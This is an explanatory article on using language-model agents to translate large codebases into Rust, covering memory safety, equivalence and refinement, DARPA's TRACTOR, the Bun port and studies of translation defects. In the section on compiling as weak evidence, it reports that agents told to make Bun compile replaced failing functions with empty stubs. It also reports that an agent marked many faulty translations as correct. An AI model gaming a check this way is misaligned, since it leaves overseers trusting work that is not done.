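# How Reliable Is AI-Written Code in Large Translation Projects? Equivalence, Memory Safety, Testing, Proof and Review

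## Machine translation of whole codebases: what is being done and why

Machine translation of code uses software to rewrite a program in another programming language. Tools for this have existed for decades, but they followed fixed rules and tended to produce code that few programmers wanted to maintain. Since 2025, companies, universities and government agencies have turned to large language models, and some now translate codebases hundreds of thousands of lines long. Most of this work translates C, C++ or a similar language into Rust, whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors behind serious security holes.

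The translated programs usually compile and often pass their tests, but it is harder to decide whether anyone should rely on them. That depends partly on what Rust handles that C leaves to the programmer.

### How C and Rust handle memory

In C, the programmer calls `malloc` to get a block of memory of a certain size, receives a pointer (the address of the block), and calls `free` when the program no longer needs it. The language does not check whether the program accesses memory outside the block or uses the pointer after the call to `free`. Both errors are undefined behaviour, which means the C standard does not define what happens, so the compiled program may crash, carry on with corrupted data, or run an attacker's instructions.

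A buffer overflow is an access past the end of a block. Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives a toy example. A program sets aside eight bytes for a password, copies in whatever the user supplied, and keeps a separate variable, `success`, to record whether the password was right. If the input is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite `success`, and the program lets the user in. (The correct password in the example has eight characters, and C stores a zero byte after every string, so even an honest login writes one byte too many.)

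A use-after-free is a temporal memory error, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps the pointer and uses it later, when the memory may already hold something else. Such a bug can stay hidden for years because it does damage only if another part of the program has received that memory in the meantime.

Memory-safety flaws in C and C++ account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, according to Wallach, who manages a US government programme on the problem. The best-known case is probably Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read past the end of a buffer. Bradley and Sastry report in *The Great Refactor* that it affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time.

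Rust manages memory through ownership, in which every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the compiler inserts the code that frees the value. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, subject to two rules enforced by a part of the compiler called the borrow checker. First, at any time a program may hold either many references that only read a value or a single one that can change it. Second, no reference may outlive the value it refers to, so a use-after-free becomes a compile error. Rust checks for overflows mostly while the program runs. An index past the end of an array stops the program with an error (a "panic") before it can touch the neighbouring memory. Together these rules and checks provide memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

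Some necessary code can't stay within these rules, such as code that calls a C library or interacts with hardware. Rust allows such code in marked `unsafe` blocks, where the program may follow raw, unchecked pointers and the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee memory safety. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) state in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that a Rust program that compiles is memory-safe if neither it nor anything it depends on contains `unsafe`. Such a program may still compute the wrong answer, and a translation that wraps everything in `unsafe` keeps C's memory-safety risks.

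There is decent evidence that switching to Rust improves memory safety. Google has spent several years moving sensitive parts of Android to Rust, and Bradley and Sastry report that the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% to 24% over six years. The obstacle has been the cost of rewriting old code. Wallach cites one industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

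### Three ways to translate a program

A rule-based transpiler translates by fixed rules, without a language model. The standard one for this pair of languages is C2Rust. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* works through a C function that swaps two numbers, given pointers to both:

```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

Trimmed of everything that doesn't bear on memory, C2Rust's output for it is:

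```rust
unsafe fn swap(a: *mut c_int, b: *mut c_int) {
    let tmp: c_int = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

This is the C function in Rust syntax. `*mut` marks a raw pointer, and `unsafe` means that the compiler guarantees nothing about where those pointers lead. A Rust programmer would have declared `a` and `b` as borrowed references (`&mut`) and needed no `unsafe`. C2Rust can't do that because the C text lacks information that the borrow checker needs, namely how long the two numbers live and whether `a` and `b` might point to the same one. C allows a call that swaps a number with itself, which is harmless, but safe Rust rejects it because it would take two references that can both change one value. To produce the safe version, a translator therefore has to look at every place in the program that calls `swap`.

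Language models are much better at inferring what the programmer meant, and one way to use them is to call the model separately for each function. Intel's tool IDEAS, the subject of Arvinte and Cornelius's post, does this. Ordinary software decides what to translate next and sends the model the relevant Rust written so far, along with examples of how the C program uses that piece. The model returns only the translated piece. A line at the top of each file makes the compiler reject any `unsafe`, and IDEAS calls the model again until the code compiles or it runs out of attempts. The method is easy to control, but if the model picks a poor Rust form for a data structure early on, that choice can block correct translations of functions that use the structure much later.

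The Intel team tried IDEAS on the command-line example program of libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git, and withheld the test suite. IDEAS translated about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust. The translation cost an average of 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables. All of the Rust compiled, and none of it used `unsafe`. The `git help` command ran correctly, but `git blame` crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. Another was that the translation had left some file-system functions as empty placeholders. A developer working with a coding agent then spent about eight hours and $6.50 in model fees repairing the program until it completed the official benchmark script.

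The third approach is to give the whole program to an agent, a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running tools and reacting to the results. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst describe ACTOR, a system that consists of little more than two prompts. The first, which is 166 words long for a library, is an instruction to produce Rust with identical output and to keep fixing errors until the code compiles. The second is an instruction to test the result against the original C. The agent decides what order to work in and can delegate parts of the work to other agents.

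Schesch and Ernst compared the approaches on 338 test cases. The agent ACTOR passed 325 in its best configuration, the rule-based tool C2Rust passed 204, and three models that each received the whole program in one call passed between 118 and 156. C2Rust's 134 failures include all 128 build variants of a single program, the digital-signature scheme SPHINCS+, which it failed because of one pair of conflicting declarations in the C code. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR 197, so on small programs fixed rules are still at least as faithful as an agent. However, C2Rust produced more unsafe code, 70% of its lines compared with 50% of ACTOR's. Much of ACTOR's unsafe code was there because the tests required an interface that C programs could call. On a second benchmark without that requirement, 1% of ACTOR's lines were unsafe.

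Agents seem to have a clearer advantage on larger programs. US government evaluators ran six new translators on libgit2, a program they had chosen themselves, and only ACTOR produced a translation that was close to correct.

### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

Those evaluators work for TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), the programme that Wallach manages at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA announced it in July 2024 and started it in June 2025 with six teams. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page gives the goal as Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million award to a team from four universities, a modest sum by the standards of the AI industry. Intel and the group behind ACTOR also take part. Another team, described in Galois' *CRISP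 & CLEAR*, combines language models with conventional program analysis and is building a separate tool to verify formally that the Rust behaves like the C.

After a year and a half, TRACTOR is still a research programme. Its second test set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, and Intel's tool gets 75 of them fully right when it can use the tests during translation. The libgit2 trial is a better guide to real software, and five of the six teams failed it. In August 2026 Arvinte and Cornelius still described IDEAS as under active development, with low-level firmware among the open challenges. Wallach sets a higher standard for success than any benchmark, which is that a team of maintainers has to have enough evidence to be willing to abandon its old C code for the new Rust.

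The Great Refactor is a proposal to apply such tools rather than invent new ones. Bradley and Sastry published it in August 2025 with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They want a non-profit with a fixed lifetime and tens of staff to move 100 million lines of widely used open-source code to Rust before 2030, for $100 million. They expect this to save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million each and that every fix costs $3,000. Each avoided vulnerability would then save $27,000, so the code would need to contain about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines. That rate may well be right for old C libraries, but it is a guess, and the estimated savings depend on it.

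A second difficulty is choosing which libraries to translate. Bradley and Sastry look for libraries that have few maintainers and little money but enough tests to validate a translation. Wallach observes that legacy codebases often lack sophisticated test suites, and neglected ones probably do too.

The Great Refactor seems not to have progressed since 2025. The web version, IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), still includes an appeal for people to build the project. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article from early 2026, lists the $100 million among the things the project has yet to secure. It also puts the limit of reliable AI translation, with human oversight, at programs of about 5,000 lines. Within months, an engineer at Anthropic had used agents to translate a program a hundred times that size.

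### The Bun port

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools for web developers, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 in Zig, a young systems language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the move to Rust.

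The motive was a growing list of bugs. In one, a script could reset a compression stream while a background thread was still writing to it, and the thread then wrote into freed memory. Bun is unusually prone to such errors because its JavaScript engine frees its own objects automatically, while the Zig code around it has to free everything by hand. Wherever the two meet, something can be freed twice, too early or not at all. The team already ran a memory-error detector on every commit and fed random inputs to Bun around the clock, but Sumner wanted the compiler to catch these mistakes before the code ran.

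The port was a mechanical translation, a file-by-file rewrite that keeps the program's structure and behaviour. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had agents write down how long each piece of data has to live. After a trial on three files, he set the agents on the rest. At the peak, about 64 ran in parallel and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute, while other agents reviewed their work. None of that first draft worked, so the agents fixed compiler errors, about 16,000 at one stage, and then the failing tests. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. The work began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner merged the result into Bun's main codebase on 14 May, with the whole suite passing.

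At Anthropic's public prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents for each line of Zig. The Great Refactor budgets $1 a line, and the industry estimate for rewriting by hand was $1,000 a line. These figures don't cover the same things. Sumner's excludes his salary and all the work after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that it also seems to exclude the computers that ran the tests. Sumner didn't have to pay for the model use, because, as Willison (2026) remarks, free tokens are a perk of working at Anthropic.

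The main account of the port comes from a company that sells the tool that did the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. The model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company's coding product, Claude Code, runs on Bun. The code and test suite are public, so outsiders can check much of the account, but they can't check the cost or Sumner's estimate that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year.

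Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June. By early July anyone could install that version as a preview build, and the software company Prisma had launched the public beta of its Prisma Compute service on it. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge. The release also added many new features, so the port can't account for all of that delay. Development has continued in Rust since then, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) presented the October release.

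### Faster than anyone can check

By July, Bun's Rust code came to about 780,000 lines. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need nine days to read it once, while the agents took only eleven days to write it and get it past the tests. Bradley and Sastry had already written in 2025 that human review time, rather than translation, was becoming the bottleneck.

The gap seems to have widened after the merge. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from the account that Bun's agents use on 9 July, and 2,475 on 27 July. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* put the project's total at over 5,000. Both writers are critics of the port, and unmerged proposals can't hurt users. But the agents' queue nearly doubled in eighteen days, which means they produce changes faster than Bun's maintainers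 can decide on them.

Some translations are easier to check than Bun's. In February 2026, Kling (2026) announced in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the web browser Ladybird would move parts of its C++ code to Rust. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the first port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, and its output had to match the old version's byte for byte. This code reads and compiles JavaScript, so anyone can run both versions on the same file and compare the results. Most of what Bun does, such as serving network connections or watching files for changes, has no single output to compare.

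Compiling is weak evidence that a translation is correct, because a program can compile with parts of it missing. When Sumner told the agents to get Bun's components to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs, much like the placeholders in Intel's libgit2. Natural-looking code is even weaker evidence, because a model's mistakes are written in the same fluent Rust as the rest of its output, whereas C2Rust's output looks machine-made, which puts a reader on guard. The software company Canonical is funding a doctoral project on this problem. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), which announces the project, recommends treating generated code as untrusted until there is evidence that it preserves the original's behaviour.

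The hardest errors to find are in plausible but unsound code, which compiles, reads naturally and passes its tests, yet permits wrong behaviour or memory errors. (Rust programmers use "unsound" more narrowly, for a library that lets safe code cause undefined behaviour.) Bun's port from Zig to Rust is an example. It passed a suite of more than a million checks, but Sumner's team has since fixed 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. Intel's libgit2 translation doesn't quite qualify, because nobody had run the tests on it and it crashed on first use.

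## Behavioural equivalence, and code that looks the same but acts differently

We can call a translation wrong only if we know what it should have done. Old C code rarely comes with a specification, so the code itself has to serve as one, and Wallach asks what "equivalent" can mean in that case. The two usual answers give the same result for most inputs but different results for many of the inputs that matter for security.

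### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs and effects for every input. Effects include the files a program writes, the messages it sends and its exit code. Someone has to decide which effects count. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) compares return values, printed output, exit codes, error messages, written files and callbacks, but does not call a translation defective if only its error messages differ. Comparisons normally leave out speed and memory use, although users notice when they change.

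Refinement asks for less. A translation refines its source if everything it can do is something the source was allowed to do. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, make this exact with traces. A trace records one complete run: the input, any other exchanges with the outside world, and the final result. If Beh(P) is the set of all traces that a program P can produce, then a translation T of a source S is

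- equivalent to S if Beh(T) = Beh(S),
- a refinement of S if Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S).

Where S can do only one thing with an input, both definitions require T to do the same thing. The definitions differ where S allows more than one behaviour. C, for example, does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call, so a translation can use just one order and still be a refinement. Undefined behaviour is the extreme case because C permits anything there. Kim and colleagues therefore assign it every possible trace, which includes whatever the translation does on such an input.

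Equivalence is an unworkable standard for translating C. If a C program has a buffer overflow, an equivalent Rust program would have to be able to do anything the overflow could cause, including running an attacker's code. Even C compilers don't preserve behaviour in that sense. They may assume that undefined behaviour never happens and optimise accordingly, so two compilers can turn the same C file into programs that act differently, and no translation could match both.

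Checkers that require identical outputs also raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues ran VERT, an older checker, on 486 translations that they had proved to be refinements, and it wrongly reported counterexamples for 120 of them. Just over half of these false alarms came from invalid test inputs, but 32 arose because VERT requires equal outputs, for instance where the C had undefined behaviour and the Rust stopped with a panic.

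Both definitions also need to limit which inputs count, because a function that expects the correct length of an array can't do anything sensible with a wrong one. Kim and colleagues let the user restrict the inputs, for example to nonnegative integers. Hassnain excludes any input that breaks a condition given in the original function's name, comments or documentation.

### A password check, input by input

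Wallach's program with the eight-byte buffer is short enough to check completely. Lightly adapted, the body of its main function is:

```c
char buff[8];
int success = 0;                     // not yet logged in
strcpy(buff, argv[1]);               // copies without checking the length
if (strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)   // zero means that the strings match
    success = 1;
if (success)
    printf("Welcome!\n");
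```

Here `argv[1]` is the first thing the user types after the program's name. Wallach asked Google's model Gemini for safe, idiomatic, simple Rust and got this:

```rust
fn main() {
  let password = if let Some(arg) = args().nth(1) { arg } else { return; };
  if password == "s3cr8tpw" { println!("Welcome!"); }
}
```

The translation removes the fixed buffer and the `success` flag. A Rust string grows to fit whatever the user types, so a long input doesn't overwrite anything. Wallach says the model did the job perfectly, and for practical purposes it did. The result is less clear-cut under the two definitions.

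| Argument | C program | Rust program | Equivalent? | Refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to seven characters | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The correct password | Undefined; typically prints "Welcome!" | Prints "Welcome!" | Only in practice | Yes |
| Anything else of eight or more characters | Undefined; a long input can set `success` and let the user in | Prints nothing | No | Yes |
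| Missing | Undefined; typically crashes | Exits quietly | No | Yes |
| Up to seven bytes that aren't valid Unicode | Prints nothing | Panics | No | No |

In the last row, Rust's `args()` panics if an argument isn't valid Unicode, whereas C treats the argument as plain bytes, so the C program handles invalid Unicode as a wrong password. Strictly speaking, Gemini's translation therefore fails both definitions, but on an input that hardly anyone would type by accident.

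The correct password's closing zero byte overruns the buffer, so the C program has undefined behaviour on the only input it is meant to accept. On every shorter input it prints nothing. An empty Rust program, `fn main() {}`, is therefore a perfect refinement of Wallach's C, because it also prints nothing on those shorter inputs and the C standard permits any behaviour on the rest. A refinement check would accept this login program, which lets nobody in, and reject the sensible one over a stray byte. Giving the C buffer a ninth byte would rule the empty program out, which is a good reason to repair the source before using it as the standard.

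Refinement also allows translations of the same program to behave differently from each other. Another of Wallach's examples is a C program that greets the user by name without checking that there is a name. When the name is missing, C2Rust's version still crashes and a hand-written version prints the greeting without one, and both behaviours are acceptable.

### Four regressions in Bun

Bun's port from Zig to Rust had 19 known regressions by July 2026. Sumner attributes most of them to code that has the same syntax in both languages but a different meaning, and he documents four kinds. Undefined behaviour explains little of what went wrong.

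One of them broke hot reloading, the feature that updates a web page while the programmer is still editing it. Slightly shortened, the code was:

```zig
// Zig
assert(try dev.client_graph.insertStale(rfr.import_source, false)
    == react_refresh_index);
```

```rust
// Rust
debug_assert!(dev.client_graph.insert_stale(&rfr.import_source, false)?
    == react_refresh_index);
```

An assertion checks a condition the programmer believes to be true and stops the program if it is false. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and in release builds the compiler drops it along with its argument. In this case the argument contained a call to `insert_stale`, which adds a file to the development server's hot-reload graph. Debug builds worked, but release builds skipped that step, and some React projects failed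 with a JavaScript error about a missing property, far from the cause.

A reviewer comparing the two versions sees the same condition with the same arguments. `debug_assert!` even looks like the careful choice, because Rust programmers use it for checks that would slow down a release build. Running this case against a release build would have exposed the fault, and a linter that flags every `debug_assert!` whose argument changes state could have exposed it too.

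A panic on text of odd length came from a library call. UTF-16 is a text encoding that uses units of two bytes, and a file in it can begin with a two-byte marker. To read such a file, Bun reinterprets a run of bytes as 16-bit numbers:

```text
Zig:   reinterpretSlice(u16, bytes)    ignores a leftover byte
Rust:  bytemuck::cast_slice(bytes)     panics on a leftover byte
```

The Zig function was Bun's own helper, which rounded the length down. The Rust library `bytemuck` treats a leftover byte as the caller's mistake. A file with one extra byte used to give the script a string, but after the port it crashed the whole process. The fix, `&buf[..buf.len() & !1]`, cuts off the odd byte first.

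Both calls have the same purpose, and neither line shows the difference, which is in the helper's body and the library's documentation. Differential fuzzing, which feeds the same machine-generated inputs to both versions, would probably have caught the difference quickly if its inputs began with the marker. Random bytes match a given two-byte marker only once in 65,536 tries on average.

The filename limit was a piece of unfinished work. Bun keeps long filenames in a global list that spills into overflow blocks when it is full. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. In the Rust version the size was a constant:

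```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

The port allowed 64 names per block instead of 2,048. A comment described the 64 as a placeholder until a later phase of the port, but nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures are consistent with a main list of 8,192 names plus 4,095 overflow blocks. With 64 names per block, the capacity is 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names, compared with 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 with the larger blocks. Real projects exceeded the smaller limit and then hit a second mistake, an index one past the end of an array (`ptrs[4095]`), which the port had copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check caught it and the program panicked.

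Sixty-four is a normal block size, and the code that uses it works until the blocks run out. Only someone who opens the file that defines the constant will see the warning in the comment. A test would have needed more than 270,000 long filenames to catch the problem. Searching for leftover placeholders, or comparing the constants in the two versions, would have taken much less work.

The mildest of the four put a stray letter on the screen. Bun's `pretty` function prints coloured text by replacing short markers such as `<r>` with terminal control codes:

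```zig
Output.pretty("<r>{f}<r>", .{hyperlink});              // Zig
```

```rust
Output::pretty(format_args!("<r>{}<r>", hyperlink));   // Rust
```

In Zig, the template is a compile-time parameter, so the compiler processes the markers before the program inserts the hyperlink. Rust functions have no such parameters, so the Rust `pretty` searched the finished text, including the link, for markers. A terminal hyperlink ends in a backslash, which came directly before the second `<r>`. The function parsed this combination incorrectly, and `bun update -i` listed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. The same flaw would have altered any name that contained a marker.

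The two calls look almost identical, and neither shows the order of the two steps. Comparing the terminal output of both versions byte for byte would have revealed the difference, if the output compared included a hyperlink. The fix was to turn the Rust function into a macro, which receives the template before the program fills it in.

Sumner had kept the Rust close to the Zig so that people who knew the old code could read the two side by side. This makes a missing line easy to spot, but it doesn't help with a line that looks like the original and behaves differently.

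The agents seem to have found more faults of this kind before the merge. A programmer who posts as michaellady (2026) recovered an internal audit that Bun's team had deleted shortly before merging, and describes it in detail in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*. AI agents did part of the research for that account, so it is weak evidence. The audit lists 26 structural differences between the Zig and the Rust, four of them high-risk. Ten concern the clean-up of recycled objects, nine concern error handling, and seven concern reference counting, in which a program frees an object once nothing refers to it.

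The reference-counting faults are much like the `debug_assert!` one, in that code that looks the same acts differently. Bun's Zig function `toJS()` transfers its reference to an object to JavaScript, while the Rust function `to_js()` adds a new one. A line-by-line port therefore leaves one reference too many, and nothing ever frees the object. One high-risk leak of this general kind lost a file handle each time a script read a child process's `stdin`. michaellady checked the merged code for fixes to two of the four high-risk faults and found both fixes. Tests that compare outputs are poor at finding leaks, because the output stays the same until the process runs out of memory or handles.

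According to the same account, the merged code contained none of the `todo!` markers that agents had used for blocked work. That count did not include the 64 because it was an ordinary constant with a comment.

### Regressions that refinement permits

Bun's filename list also shows where the formal standard and the user's standard differ. With between 270,272 and about 8.4 million names, the Zig version worked and the Rust version panicked, which violates refinement as well as equivalence.

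Beyond 8.4 million names, the old Zig would also have reached the faulty index. On macOS and Linux, Bun's team compiled the Zig without bounds checks, so it would have written past the end of the array, which is undefined behaviour. Even if the port had used the right block size from the start, Rust would have panicked beyond this limit. Refinement allows that, because it allows the port to do anything once the original's behaviour is undefined. But the stray write in Zig might have landed in memory that nothing else used. A user whose enormous project had always worked would then see Bun crash after an upgrade and call that a regression, though a security engineer would prefer the crash. On Windows, the Zig builds kept their bounds checks, so both versions would have panicked. Whether the port changes behaviour here therefore depends on the operating system.

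C2SaferRust is a system that has a language model rewrite C2Rust's output. Hassnain found that its version of `uniq`, the Unix command that drops repeated lines, crashes. Hassnain does not count this as a defect, because the original C adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads. That does no harm in the builds people use, but it is undefined in the 2017 C standard, so under a strict reading a Rust `uniq` may do anything.

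A refinement result is most useful when someone has already checked that the original code is well-defined on the inputs people actually use. Without that check, the result can be true but guarantee almost nothing about how the translation behaves on those inputs.

### Which errors are common, and which are silent

Hassnain's study is the best recent count of defects in translated code. Of 34 C-to-Rust systems that use language models, it covers all eleven whose published material includes both the original C and the system's own Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on generated inputs and compared their behaviour. He counted a difference only if the C passed two detectors of undefined behaviour under two compilers and gave the same result at three optimisation levels. An AI assistant then grouped the differences by cause, so that each mistake counted once however many inputs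 revealed it. A human who relabelled a sample without seeing the assistant's labels agreed with it on the cause of all nine defects in the sample.

All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of them:

| Kind of defect | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong output or crash on ordinary inputs | 93 |
| Wrong output or crash on malformed or extreme inputs | 54 |
| The Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C | 12 |
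| Right shift of a negative number | 1 |

These are minimum figures because tests miss some bugs. When Hassnain planted known bugs in translations, the tests caught 20% to 91% of them, depending on the system. Whether all 12 defects in the third row should count depends on how a defect is defined, since some of those programs are better than their originals.

About 130 of the 160 errors are silent, meaning the program returns a wrong answer and keeps running. The other 30 or so are crashes. The systems' own checks had passed 86 of the 126 faulty translations.

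Several of the silent errors would get past a quick reading. A function for hexagonal numbers should return n(2n − 1). The Rust version sums 2i − 1 for i from 1 to n, which looks reasonable but gives n². The two formulas agree at 0 and 1, but at 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. In C2SaferRust's `tail`, the code reads the `-c` option correctly but stores it in a new local variable instead of the global one, so a request for the last three bytes prints the last three lines.

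Another function packs four bytes into one number:

```c
return o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24);   // C
```

```rust
let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;                // Rust, second byte
```

C widens each byte to a full-size integer before shifting it, but the Rust version shifts first and widens afterwards. `wrapping_shl(8)` leaves an eight-bit number unchanged, so the function only adds the four bytes. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992.

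Some of these translations date from 2024, so part of this is already out of date. Errors from that period and earlier were often cruder. *RulER* (2025) gives an example from TransCoder, an early neural translator, which turned the Java expression `N.substring(i, 11+i)` into `N.substr(i, 11+i)` in C++. The second argument is the substring's end position in Java but its length in C++, so the two expressions give the same result only when `i` is zero or the string ends at position `11+i`.

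Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, had four models from 2024 or earlier translate 176 functions from five C projects. They found 12 distinct complex bugs and 13 simple ones. In one, GPT-4o translated a check that a parser exists into a check that its old block size isn't zero:

```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;                   // C
```

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }    // Rust
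```

A Rust reference can't be null, so the translation needed no null check, but the model kept an `if` in the same place and changed its meaning. Another bug was a missing line in a text decoder, which made it return the wrong byte for invalid input. The library's unit tests check only the return code in that case, so they passed.

VERT's benchmark allows a rough comparison between older and newer AI translations. Hassnain tested 305 of the translations released with VERT, whose published files date from 2024, and found defects in 48. Kim and colleagues had gpt-6-sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, produce new translations of the benchmark's 519 programs. They obtained computer-checked proofs that 486 translations are refinements, found three real errors and got no usable verdict on the other 30. The improvement on these small functions is large, but the methods differ and the programs average 13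 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about whole codebases.

The three remaining errors occur only in unusual conditions. Two require the computer to run out of memory. C's `calloc` then returns a null pointer, which the program can pass on, while Rust's `vec!` panics. Kim and colleagues concede that one might want to accept this difference. The third error needs a string of more than four billion characters. Both versions store the string's length in a 32-bit integer, where a length of 2³² + 3 becomes 3. The C version then reads three characters, while the Rust version loops over the whole string, runs past the end of its array and panics.

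On larger programs, current agents still make mistakes that users could run into. Hassnain tested 149 translations by ACTOR, the two-prompt agent from 2026, and found 57 defects in 36 of them. ACTOR had counted 26 of those 36 translations as correct. About half of the defects involve reading numbers. C's `scanf` and `strtol` skip a space before a number and take the 3 from "3.14", while Rust's `parse` rejects both inputs. Other translations crash on text that isn't valid Unicode, as Gemini's password check does.

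These mismatches resemble Bun's odd-byte panic. In each case the model chose the Rust function that a competent programmer would also have chosen, and it differs from the original function only in edge cases. As models improve, such mismatches will probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors, since plain logic errors seem to be the ones disappearing. Tests with clean, typical inputs are unlikely to find them.

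The pattern seems to extend beyond Rust, although there is less evidence. *Kaizen* (2026) studied translations from CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics chips, to OpenMP, a standard for parallel programs. It lists nine kinds of error that the compiler reports and six that it misses and that appear only on certain inputs. Those six include wrong loop bounds and assumptions about execution that hold in CUDA but not in OpenMP. These counts don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

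An error's severity is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) analysed 84 attempts by agents to translate whole projects. In one, an agent translated the line-counting tool `tokei` into Go competently except for an off-by-one error in the counting. That error made 96% of the tests fail, so nobody could have shipped it by accident. The `ptrs[4095]` mistake in Bun was also an off-by-one error, but it passed from Zig into Rust unnoticed because it had no effect until a project had enough files.

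## Memory safety and soundness in translated Rust

None of the four regressions that Sumner documents in Bun is a memory error. This is encouraging, since Sumner moved Bun to Rust largely to get rid of memory errors, but it doesn't mean the port has none. Within two days of the merge in May 2026, a bug report showed that Rust code without `unsafe` could read freed memory by calling Bun's functions.

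### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Arguments about translated Rust often run together four different properties:

| Property | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | The safe parts follow the borrow checker's rules | Code inside `unsafe` can break them |
| It has few unsafe blocks | A memory error can start in only a few places | One bad block is enough |
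| A test run shows no undefined behaviour | The checking tool found no violation in that run | Other inputs, callers or thread timings |
| It is sound | No safe code that calls it can cause undefined behaviour | Wrong answers, memory leaks, panics |

Only the last of these is what Rust programmers mean when they call a function safe. The documentation of Rust's *Miri*, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour, defines soundness as never causing undefined behaviour when arbitrary safe code calls it, even in combination with other sound code. Written out, a library L is sound if

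- for every safe program C that uses L, and every execution e of C, e contains no undefined behaviour.

A test suite is a single C, and running it produces one e, or a few if thread timing varies, so testing checks only a tiny part of what the definition covers.

The definition also determines who is at fault. A function marked `unsafe` comes with conditions, and a caller who breaks them is responsible for the result. If a caller triggers undefined behaviour without writing `unsafe`, the function it called is at fault.

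Soundness is only loosely related to the number of `unsafe` blocks. Code with no `unsafe` is sound as long as everything it depends on is sound. But Rust's standard library needs a great deal of `unsafe` to manage memory, and its developers aim to make it sound too. Even in a large library, one careless line can make the whole library unsound.

### The PathString fault

Bun has a small type called `PathString` for file paths. It doesn't copy the path, but only records where the bytes are and how many there are. The bug report, issue 30719 on Bun's GitHub page, was about this type. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the steps that trigger the fault, and in simplified form the code looks like this:

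```rust
impl PathString {
    pub fn init(bytes: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: bytes.as_ptr(), len: bytes.len() }
    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}

let buffer: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(&b"/tmp/a"[..]);
let path = PathString::init(&buffer);
drop(buffer);                     // frees the bytes
println!("{:?}", path.slice());   // reads them anyway
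```

The last four lines are ordinary safe Rust, and they compile because `init` discards the lifetime of the reference it takes. A lifetime is the part of a reference's type that records how long the reference stays valid. `init` returns a `PathString`, which has no lifetime, so the compiler has no record that `path` depends on `buffer` and allows the program to free `buffer`.

The borrow checker checks the call to `slice`, but against the wrong object. When a programmer leaves out a lifetime, Rust fills one in by a fixed rule, which here ties the result to `path` instead of `buffer`. Because `path` still exists, the borrow checker accepts the call.

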